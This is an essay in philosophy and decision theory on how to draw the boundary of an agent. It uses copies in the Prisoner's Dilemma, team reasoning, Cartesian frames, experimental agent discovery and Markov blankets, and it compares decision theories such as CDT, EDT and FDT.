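The uncertainty also doesn't help with the twins, because both are real players with something to gain. Whichever twin you are, taking the thousand leaves you $1,000 richer whatever the other does, so CDT recommends taking it no matter how likely you are to be either twin. You might even know which twin you are, because you have a blue hat and your copy has a red one. Carlsmith adds that a predictor might study your genes, or many people like you, without simulating anyone.

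This reply seems right about selfish agents. Under CDT, a player who cares equally about both payoffs cooperates even when they know who they are.

### Evidence, dependence and identity

Carlsmith's case may seem to show that you and your copy are one agent, but three different claims could explain why you should cooperate:

- What I do is evidence of what my copy does.
- What my copy does depends on what I do.
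- What my copy does is something I do.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes into account whatever your choice is evidence for, including the choices of people you have no influence on. If you and a stranger read the same weather forecast, your taking an umbrella is evidence that the stranger has taken one too, even though it doesn't cause them to.

The program-based theories rely on dependence, but dependence doesn't make the copies' two acts a single act. In the earlier example of the two machines with opposite wiring, both acts depend on the routine R, but one machine cooperates whenever the other defects. Dependence between copies also runs in both directions. As Carlsmith notes, your copy is your puppet only in the sense that you are also its puppet. It may be more accurate to say that the shared computation determines both acts than that either copy controls the other.

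To see what identity would add, suppose that after the game a button appears in your room but not in your copy's. Pressing it costs you $1 and gives your copy $2. If you are selfish and exist only in this room, you shouldn't press it, however closely your choices matched your copy's during the game. If you are a single agent present in both rooms, you gain a net $1 by pressing it.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require you and your twin to be the same agent, because each twin cares only about its own money. He also imagines that the authorities have changed your copy's values, so that it wants to make paperclips while you want to build a utopia. He thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are similar enough and you both gain from cooperating. These two players could hardly be one agent, since their aims are so different.

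### Asking "What should we do?"

People who are not copies can also reason as if they were parts of one agent. In the game of Hi-Lo, two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low:

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments, even when the two options have neutral labels. Standard game theory doesn't explain this choice, even though it seems obvious. If the other player chooses High with probability p, High is worth 2p to you and Low is worth 1 – p, so you should choose High if p is above a third. To work out p, you have to ask what the other player expects you to do, which depends on what they think you expect of them. Knowing that you are both perfectly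 rational doesn't stop this regress, because you should both choose High if you both expect High, and Low if you both expect Low.

Exact copies who follow EDT can avoid the regress. They know their choices will match, so High is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. Most Hi-Lo players don't have this information.

Theories of team reasoning replace the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes the economist Michael Bacharach's definition, according to which a person reasons as a team member if she works out the best combination of actions the team could take and then does her part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose High, so players who reason this way choose High without first predicting each other's choices. Each player still chooses only her own move, unlike someone choosing from the list of four pairs of moves.

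Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning step by step. Each player starts from these premises:

1. I am a member of group S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants to maximise U, a measure of how well the group does.
4. It is common knowledge in S that the combination A gives the highest U.

She concludes that she should do her part of A. "Identifying" with a group here means thinking of it as one agent with one aim. If S has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning, and the second premise is only that the person regards herself as an agent. Standard decision theory usually leaves that premise unstated.

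In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same reasoning leads both players to cooperate. Ken Binmore has called such conclusions "a wrong analysis of the wrong game", because the payoffs are supposed to include everything that governs the players' choices. On his view, a player who would get more by defecting whatever the other does should defect, and anyone who cooperates must have different payoffs. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants to achieve *as an individual agent*. A player who identifies with the pair has a different aim, which the standard table doesn't include.

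### Why caring about the pair is not enough

It might seem simpler to say that cooperative players care about each other. In the usual version of the twins' game, that is enough, as the table of added payoffs showed. Gold and Sugden use different payoffs to show that it isn't always enough. Each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. The average payoffs are then:

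| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8 | 5 |
| You defect | 5 | 6 |

Suppose both players want only to maximize this average, but each still asks "What should I do?" If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 5 + 3p and defecting is worth 6 – p. Cooperating is better only if p is above 25%, and as in Hi-Lo, the game doesn't determine p. Two benevolent players who expect each other to defect will both defect. To rule this out, they need to change what they regard as the agent as well as what they want.

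### When the other player may not be on the team

The argument so far assumes that each player knows the other is reasoning as a team member. Bacharach also considered players who aren't sure of this. Let ω be the probability that each player identifies with the pair, independently of the other, and assume that a player who doesn't will defect. The team needs a protocol, a plan that assigns an action to each player but is followed only by those who turn out to be team members.

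If the protocol is for both to cooperate, the expected average payoff in the last game is:

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 – ω) + 6(1 – ω)²

If ω is 0.8, the protocol of cooperating gives 5.12 + 1.6 + 0.24 = 6.96, where the terms cover the cases in which two players, one player and neither player identify with the pair. A protocol under which both defect gives 6 for certain, and one under which only a particular player should cooperate gives 5 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2. Team members should therefore cooperate. If ω is 0.4, the protocol of cooperating gives only 5.84, so they should defect. Cooperating and defecting are equally good when ω is 0.5.

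This calculation is made from the pair's point of view, before anyone knows who identifies with it. A player reasoning as a team member already knows that she identifies with the pair. If ω is 0.4 and she assumes that the other player will follow the same protocol if they are on the team too, cooperating gives an expected average of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, which is better than the 6 from defecting. Bacharach's formula favours defecting because it also counts the case in which she isn't on the team and the other player cooperates alone. As in the coin toss with Alice, Bob and Clare, the advice depends on whether the agent includes someone she might have been.

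With the twins' usual payoffs, the average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither does. A team member should therefore cooperate however small ω is, even if she is almost certain that the other player will defect and leave her with nothing, because the pair does better with one person cooperating than with none. Robert Sugden finds this too demanding. In his version, people do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. That reason might be a promise, or long experience of people doing their part.

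### Whether the unit is a matter of choice

Bacharach thought that whether a player thinks in terms of "I" or "we" depends on how she frames the game. She does not choose this unit of agency, because features of the game bring one frame or the other to mind. Hi-Lo strongly suggests "we". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may notice that both would gain by cooperating, or that the other player could double-cross her. Bacharach compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. These two ways of seeing the game could help to explain why, according to Gold and Sugden, typically 40 to 50% of people cooperate in anonymous, one-off experiments with money at stake.

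On Bacharach's view, a player is right to cooperate if she identifies with the pair and to defect if she doesn't. He didn't claim that anyone *ought* to identify with a group. His account works well as psychology, but it can't help a player who can see the game both ways and wants to know which way to see it. Frames can change, and asking "Would you like to dance?" may get the other person to think in terms of "we". Margaret Gilbert would describe the same question as the start of a joint commitment, which gives both people obligations.

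Susan Hurley thought people could assess the unit of agency. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, she argues that we can evaluate the consequences of acts without assuming that the individual is always the unit. One person can belong to several overlapping units, so we can ask which should operate. In earlier work, which Gold and Sugden quote, she advised people to survey the possible units and ask how they themselves can contribute to "the realization of the best unit possible in the circumstances".

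Hurley's proposal fits Hi-Lo well because both players get the same payoff in every case and so agree that acting as a pair is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they need a standard for comparing units, because a selfish player's own payoff gives a different ranking from the average of both payoffs. For this standard, Hurley used goals that are good to pursue no matter who pursues them. Bacharach denied that a goal could exist without being some agent's goal. If he was right, we have to pick an agent before we can say which unit is best.

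Choosing the pair as the unit doesn't determine what the pair should want, either. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that team reasoning can justify any outcome that is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. For example, a team might add your payoff to ten times the other player's. In the standard twins' game, mutual cooperation then scores 3 + 30 = 33, but your cooperating while the other player defects scores 0 + 50 = 50, so the team does best if you let the other player exploit you. Gold and Sugden avoid this by assuming that the team treats both players alike. That assumption is natural for exact copies but less obvious for two people with different needs.

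### Rovane's account of agents

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) and later papers, the philosopher Carol Rovane gives a general account of what makes something an agent. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, summarises it as the view that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to meeting the requirements of individual rationality. These requirements include resolving contradictions among one's beliefs, accepting what those beliefs imply, and ranking one's options without cycles. A commitment to meeting them all is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means acting on one's judgement of what is best given everything one thinks.

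Nothing in this account requires the relevant thoughts to be in one human body. Rovane's example is a philosophy department that wants to give its PhD students a reasonable set of requirements. Suppose three professors vote on a thesis, an exam and a seminar:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Thesis | Exam | Seminar |
| Ben | Exam | Seminar | Thesis |
| Cora | Seminar | Thesis | Exam |

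By two votes to one, the professors prefer the thesis to the exam, the exam to the seminar, and the seminar to the thesis. Each professor has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If a student asks why there is a thesis, the professors can only say how the vote went. If they instead pool all their thoughts about the curriculum and work out what would be best given all of them, they can give the student a reason. Rovane thinks the department then has its own point of view and is an agent in the same sense as a person.

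Ann's thoughts about the curriculum now belong to the department's point of view, and her thoughts about her own career belong to another. Rovane concludes that the second point of view belongs to an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Several agents can share one human life without anyone being irrational, because there may be no commitment to unify everything in that life. Rovane doesn't accept Korsgaard's argument that we must be unified because we have only one body. A body's movements do need to be coordinated, but animals coordinate theirs without deliberating about what would be best overall.

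On Rovane's account, being alike is neither necessary nor sufficient for being one agent. Ann, Ben and Cora disagree, but they can form one agent because they are committed to resolving their disagreements on this subject. The selfish twins agree about everything, but each is committed only to unity among the thoughts in their own room, so the account seems to count them as two agents even though their choices are certain to match. They could become one agent by taking up a joint project, but it is an open question whether either has a reason to.

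### Whether a commitment can create the agent who makes it

A commitment normally belongs to someone, so if agents exist only because of commitments, it is hard to see who could make the first one. Groups are the easier case because the people who set up a department exist before it does, whereas an individual person has no earlier founder. Rovane replies that an agent consists only of thoughts and actions related in the right way. A human being starts life with a brain and a capacity to reason, takes up small projects that require a little unity, and gradually takes up larger ones. Agency could develop this way without anyone outside the process to start it, much as a language can develop without a first speaker who already knows it.

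This makes the origin of agents less mysterious, but their boundaries are still a problem. Bayne (2000), in a review of *The Bounds of Agency*, points out that Rovane's view is circular. She holds that a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate, but to know which thoughts I ought to take into account, I need to know which ones are mine. For example, I should resolve a contradiction between two of my beliefs, but I don't have to resolve every disagreement between my beliefs and yours.

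Rovane can answer that projects set the boundary. On this view, the department should consider whatever thoughts bear on the curriculum and can ignore what Ann thinks about her garden. But a student's thoughts about the curriculum bear on it too, and the student need not be part of the department. Lewis-Martin raises a similar objection about people who try to persuade their friends to vote for a party. They may be as committed to its success as its members are, so commitment alone doesn't distinguish members from outsiders.

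Lewis-Martin prefers to draw the agent's boundary around processes that keep one another going and would run down if any of them stopped. If John and Jane agree to paint their house and John hurts himself, Jane can carry on, so they don't form a group agent. If they run a painting company in which John finds the customers and Jane does the painting, each job depends on the other, so the company may be a group agent. By this test, the twins are not a group agent, since neither keeps the other going. But the test was not designed to determine whether they should cooperate, and whether they sustain each other seems irrelevant to that decision.

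The twins' game also shows when a commitment can be justified to the people who make it. Suppose two selfish players meet beforehand and can sign a contract that binds both to cooperate, but only if both sign. Each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it, so even CDT recommends signing. Once they are in separate rooms, one player's private commitment to the pair doesn't cause the other to make one. After making such a commitment, a player may judge her choice by what is good for the pair, but under CDT she had no reason to make it. EDT and the program-based theories do give an exact copy a reason, because her copy will make the same commitment. (Cartesian frames include a formal account of how one agent can be part of another, but that is a matter of structure and not of what anyone has reason to join.)

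### Drawing the boundary around common knowledge

A participant in an online discussion of decision theory suggested a boundary that doesn't depend on finding each agent's "real" program. The participant proposed treating the parties' common knowledge about one another as a shared decision procedure, an "adjudicator", that each party can let influence what it does. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The adjudicator belongs to neither party and need not include everything either of them knows.

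Suppose it is common knowledge between the mail and weather machines that both use the routine R and that R ignores memory in this game. Neither machine knows what is in the other's memory. The adjudicator would contain R and the payoffs but not the memories, and it would recommend that both cooperate. This gives a definite answer to Hanson's question about where the program ends and the data begin, at least for a particular pair of machines. The mail machine might share more common knowledge with a different partner, and the boundary would then move.

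The proposal can conflict with the program-based theories. Two exact copies that don't know they are copies run the same computation, but they have no common knowledge of this from which to build an adjudicator. Two very different machines, however, might have plenty of common knowledge because they have read each other's code in public.

Common knowledge is also hard to establish. Suppose each machine gets a private note saying that both use R, but neither knows whether the other got a note. Both then know that they both use R, but this isn't common knowledge. Bacharach's theory suggests a weaker requirement. Gold and Sugden illustrate it with a secret organisation whose members all take the same oath but know only a few of the others. Each member knows that if someone else belongs, that person has taken the oath and knows the same about the other members. An adjudicator could perhaps use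 this kind of conditional knowledge.

Each party still has to decide whether to follow the adjudicator. In Hi-Lo, a player who expects the other to follow it gets 2 by following it too and nothing otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player who follows CDT will still defect, even if she expects the other to follow the adjudicator. The players can use common knowledge to work out what a shared decision would be, but this selfish player needs some further reason to treat that decision as her own.

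## Where the agent ends and its surroundings begin

A player who wonders whether a shared decision is her own is also a physical part of the world she is reasoning about. Standard models of choice leave this out. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the omission with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen, affects only through the controller, and can hold in his mind in full. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life, which contains her, so she does have to think about herself.

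Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could simulate AIXI, so it never considers an environment that contains AIXI.

Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways. She has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a full model of it. She can think about herself and try to improve herself. And she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These differences overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy has room for copies of her, and if it contains any, it is unclear which movements count as her output.

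### Taking $5 instead of $10

Being part of the world causes trouble even without copies. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it proves that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The program can reason as follows:

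1. If P has a proof, my search will find it, and I will take the $5.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of P will be true. The second half will be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove step 3 can also prove P. So if the program searches long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5. No step in the proof is mistaken, but the second half of P is true only because the program won't take the $10. The program wrongly treats it as information about what it would get by taking the $10.

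Demski and Garrabrant argue that even if real agents are always a little unsure what they will do, this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that they compare their options sensibly. For example, an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits will expect turning right to end badly. Making the agent occasionally try each option at random helps it learn, but it can learn the wrong lesson. A guard who steals once at random may get away with it, but an employer who can foresee a habit of stealing won't hire the guard.

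The right answer is obvious from outside. The version of the essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website offers the explanation that we can ask how a different agent would do in the same problem only if we have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a gap where the agent fits. Making that division is most of the work, and Emmy has to do it from inside.

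### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant devised a mathematical language for such divisions. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set of possible worlds, W. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·):

- A is the set of options open to the agent.
- E is the set of states the environment can be in.
- The dot is a rule that assigns a world, a · e, to each option a and state e.

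A frame is a decision table with worlds in its cells. It contains no probabilities, and it contains utilities only if the worlds are themselves utilities.

Take two switches, each of which can be up or down. There are four worlds, UU, UD, DU and DD, where the first letter gives the position of the first switch and the second letter that of the second. If the agent sets the first switch, the frame is:

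| | Second up | Second down |
|---|---|---|
| First up | UU | UD |
| First down | DU | DD |

If the agent sets the second switch, rows and columns change places:

| | First up | First down |
|---|---|---|
| Second up | UU | DU |
| Second down | UD | DD |

An agent who sets both has four options and an environment with only one state:

| | The only state |
|---|---|
| Both up | UU |
| First up, second down | UD |
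| First down, second up | DU |
| Both down | DD |

An agent who sets neither has one option, and the environment has four states:

| | Both up | First up, second down | First down, second up | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only option | UU | UD | DU | DD |

Some differences between frames don't matter. Suppose the agent can move the first switch with either hand, and the worlds don't record which. The first table then has four rows, in two identical pairs. Garrabrant and colleagues delete duplicate rows and columns, and count two frames as equivalent if the remaining tables match apart from the names of the options and states. By this standard, adding the choice of hand gives an equivalent frame, but no two of the four frames above are equivalent.

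The theory also defines when one agent is part of another. Let D be the frame of the agent who sets both switches, and let Z be a table whose rows are the positions of the first switch and whose columns are the positions of the second. Each cell of Z contains one of D's options instead of a world. Combining Z with D replaces each option with the world that D assigns to it. The result is the frame for the first switch, in which the agent chooses the row and the columns belong to the environment. In general, C is a subagent of D if combining some table over D's options with D gives a frame equivalent to C.

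The agent who sets only the first switch and the agent who sets only the second are therefore both subagents of the agent who sets both switches, but neither is a subagent of the other. The agent who sets nothing is a subagent of all the others.

Subagents of this kind resemble the members of a team. Another kind faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like someone who could set both switches but has promised to leave the second one up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency breaks down into these two steps: the larger agent gives up some options, and then shares control over the rest. (Either step may change nothing.)

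### Moving a choice across the boundary

A choice can cross the boundary in either direction. Moving the second switch into the agent turns the first frame into the frame for both switches, but moving it out again doesn't restore the first frame. In the general form of this operation, the environment settles how the second switch responds to each position of the first, so it has four states instead of two:

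| | Second up regardless | Second down regardless | Same as first | Opposite of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First up | UU | UD | UU | UD |
| First down | DU | DD | DD | DU |

The switches can also represent the twins' moves, with "up" for cooperating and "down" for defecting. The first two columns are then CDT's two dependency hypotheses, and in the third the moves always match. Program-based theorists and causal decision theorists can both accept the table, but program-based theorists reason about an exact copy as if the third column were certain, while causal decision theorists give it zero probability.

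The choice of worlds matters too. If the twins are exact copies and W contains only worlds that can occur, W excludes UD and DU. The first twin's row for cooperating then contains only UU, and the row for defecting contains only DD. The columns are therefore identical, and once we delete the duplicates, the frame for one twin is the same as the frame for the pair. To distinguish the two frames, a causal decision theorist has to include worlds that can't occur.

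A coarser description can also make different agents indistinguishable. Suppose the switches control one staircase light, which is on when their positions match, and the worlds record only whether the light is on. The frames for the first and second switches are then identical.

The theory of Cartesian frames describes exactly how different choices of agent are related, but it contains no rule for picking one. Even the agent and the environment differ only in their position in the table, since exchanging rows and columns turns each into the other. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes the same symmetry in a standard model of machine learning. In that model, an agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into an observation. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations therefore turns every agent into an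 environment and vice versa.

### Whether agency depends on a reference frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent has no answer until someone adopts a "reference frame", by which they mean a set of prior commitments, not a Cartesian frame. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that each requires a commitment of its own. If they are right, we can't choose between Cartesian frames by finding out which system is an agent unless we have already made such commitments.

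An agent must first be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only around the network's last few layers.

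An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. To test for the difference with a causal model, we have to choose the model's variables, and some choices reveal an agent where others don't.

The condition that an agent must have goals is too easy to meet. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. Any behaviour is also consistent with the system valuing every outcome equally. We therefore need a further principle to infer goals from behaviour, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help us predict behaviour.

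Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires the rule itself to change.

Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that the best achievable value of an action can depend on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a robot's command "left" passes through a random device that sends it left 80% of the time and right otherwise. Moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 0. If the device belongs to the surroundings, the robot's option is the command, which is worth 8 on average, but if the device belongs to the robot, its option is the movement itself, which is worth 10.

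But Jiang also points out that many learning algorithms behave the same way wherever one draws the boundary, once their method of approximating values is fixed. A quantity can therefore depend on the boundary even when the system's behavior does not. These algorithms already have a rule for choosing, so the boundary affects only how we describe them. In the twins' game, the players are still looking for a rule, and the boundary affects which one they are advised to follow.

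Abel and colleagues variously claim that in "many" cases, "nearly all" cases, or at least some, whether a system counts as an agent depends on the reference frame. Some systems might therefore still count as agents in every reasonable frame. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that someone has to make it. They leave open how to choose well, and mention predictive power as one possible standard. They don't formally define a reference frame or give a proof. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) formally defines an agent in a way that explicitly depends on such choices, including what to observe and over how long, and allows comparisons only between systems for which these choices match.

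### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents by experiment instead of assuming which systems are agents. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In the main example of "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It can head left or right, but 25% of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The experimenter then lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right to 10% and lets the mouse learn this. Heading right would then succeed only 30% of the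 time, so the mouse heads left. It would also head left if the chance of cheese on the right stayed at 90% but the ice made it slip 75% of the time.

The experimenter can separate goals from means by breaking causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse changes its rule for choosing a direction when the way it gets cheese changes, but not if the direction has no effects. The procedure therefore labels the direction a decision and the cheese a goal.

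Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under certain assumptions. One is that every agent plays its best response to the other agents' rules, which means treating those rules as fixed. A causal decision theorist treats the other twin the same way, so the procedure can't serve as a neutral test between causal decision theory and its rivals.

The procedure also takes the variables as given, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory makes a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings, the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

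The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. An actor-critic system is a learning program with a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents, since the actor aims for a high rating from the critic and the critic aims for accurate predictions. A coarser model contains one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. But they consider it a mistake when the procedure merges a human and a robot with the same goal into one agent, though a defender of team reasoning might not.

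To apply the procedure to the twins, we have to decide what an experimenter can change separately. If the experimenter can change the decision rule in one room without changing the rule in the other, there are two agents. If the twins' shared routine is a single mechanism, there is one decision with effects in both rooms. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Treating the moves of two exact copies as separate variables goes against this advice, but we could follow it either by merging the moves into one variable or by allowing the copies to differ.

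*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a score for how much better we can predict a choice by assuming it serves a goal than by assuming it is random. A mouse that can tell where the cheese is and heads towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always heads towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

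This score also depends heavily on which variables we use. Any deterministic system gets the highest score if we count its own actions as its goal. If we fail to measure what a system is really pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides.

Suppose both twins cooperate. If we treat the pair as the agent and their total payoff as its goal, the score is 1.39, the highest possible for two moves. If we treat one twin as the agent and its own payoff as the goal, the score is 0.69, also the highest possible. The single twin scores this high even though cooperating with a cooperator gives it the lower of its two available payoffs, because reliably getting the worst result counts as much as reliably getting the best.

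MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives negative scores for doing worse than chance. It gives the pair 1.39 and the single twin –0.69, so the pair looks more like the agent. But if both twins defect, the pair scores –1.39 and the single twin 0.69. The result depends on what the twins have done, so it can't help a player who is still deciding.

### Statistical boundaries

Another approach looks for boundaries in the statistics of a system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

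P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

A cell membrane is the usual illustration of a Markov blanket. If the cell's chemistry and its surroundings affect each other only through the membrane, the two are statistically independent given a full record of what happens at the membrane. Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to describe how things persist.

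Earlier researchers mostly assumed that a blanket existed and specified where it was. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for blankets. It labels each small part of a system as inside, boundary or surroundings, and favours divisions that make the whole system's behaviour simple. Because the labels can change over time, it can follow a flame along a fuse even as the burning material changes. In simple tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle (a row of hanging balls that knock against one another).

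A burning fuse is hardly an agent, however. Beck and Ramstead grant that a blanket shows only that one can divide a system into two interacting parts. Their equations are also symmetric, so they describe how the surroundings respond to the object as well as how the object responds to its surroundings. The algorithm needs measurements of the small parts before it can start, and its preference for simplicity adds another standard for choosing between divisions.

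Critics have questioned how common blankets are and what they mean. Raja and colleagues argued that some interesting systems lack them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies by citing a proof that, as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have blankets in the appropriate sense. This supports the framework as a general theory of things but makes blankets less useful for identifying agents, because nearly everything would have one. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises the opposite problem for the traditional definition, which is based on independence in a system's long-run statistics. Blankets defined this way are hard to obtain in systems that are out of equilibrium, as living things are.

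Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning within a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. They object that the usefulness of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two are the same idea in different mathematical settings, and that one can treat the whole framework as a modelling tool. That answers the charge of confusing the two, but if blankets are only tools, where to draw them depends on the modeller's purposes. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests adding features for each kind of boundary, such as self-producing processes for living things. The distinction between organisms and fuses would then depend in large part on the added features.

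The twins show how a blanket can depend on what an observer knows, even when the rooms are physically the same. If you record everything that passes through the walls of the left room but don't know which program the twins run, looking inside the left player could still teach you something about the right player, so the walls are not a complete blanket. If you already know the program and its starting state, you may be able to work out everything inside the left player from the record, and then the walls are a complete blanket.

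Blankets also leave a problem about identity over time. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that finds patterns separately at each moment can't determine which of the two it is. Biehl thinks Friston's blankets, at least as formulated in 2013, have this problem.

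Biehl himself proposes looking for patterns that extend through time as well as space, in which every part makes every other part more probable. This avoids the need to match patterns from one moment to the next. But it takes the grid's cells and their rules as given, and he notes that soap bubbles have the same property without being agents. He also defines action and perception for such patterns, but leaves goals for later work.

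Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that software agents built on language models do not easily meet even the ordinary conditions for identifying an agent, such as being distinguishable from their surroundings and persisting from one session to the next. The underlying model keeps no record between calls and may answer the same prompt differently, so it can be hard to tell whether two outputs come from the same agent.

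## Whether better results can show that one view of the agent is right

If we can't use experiments and statistics to find where an agent ends, we might compare how well people do under different views of what they are. In the twins' game, two players who each regard themselves as the program running in both rooms will cooperate and get 3 each. Two players who follow CDT and regard themselves as separate bodies will defect and get 1 each. According to the argument from success, the first view is therefore better.

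Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison between decision theories. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays $1,000. They judge a theory by "utility achieved", meaning the average utility its followers can expect if they face a dilemma repeatedly. By this measure, they find that functional decision theory (FDT) does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem, and better than both with the traveller in the desert. These results support a view of the agent only if that view explains FDT's higher utility, and if higher utility is a reason to think a view correct.

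The program view recommends cooperating with some players and defecting against others. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a game in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector gets 10 against a cooperator, who gets 1. FDT players cooperate with each other but defect against CDT players. If two players' decisions match 80% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 for cooperating and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for defecting, so an FDT player who allows for imperfect matching still cooperates.

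### When a contest is fair

Any decision theory can get the best results in a problem designed to favor it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make these people rich by rewarding only them. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to the predicted choice and not to the reasoning behind it.

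Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness exactly. Suppose a game contains a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, though the game responds only to actions. It seems fairer to compare this result with a CDT agent's result in a game that contains a copy of the CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for translating a problem from one theory to another.

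The twins' game needs the same kind of translation. Suppose the program in the right room cooperates. A player in the left room who runs the same program gets 3. If we replace only the left player with someone who follows CDT, the new player gets 5. She gets 1 only if we also put a copy of her in the right room. We have to do that for the players to be twins, but then the players who earn more also have more cooperative opponents.

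### Genetic decision theory

Sylvester Kollin, a writer on decision theory, objects that FDT and CDT are not solving the same problem. He uses a scheme from Scott Garrabrant in which theories differ along three lines:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How does the agent evaluate an option? | By what it would bring about, or by what it would be evidence for |
| Which beliefs does the agent use? | Those from before its latest observations, or its current ones |
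| What is the agent? | A physical thing, or a computation |

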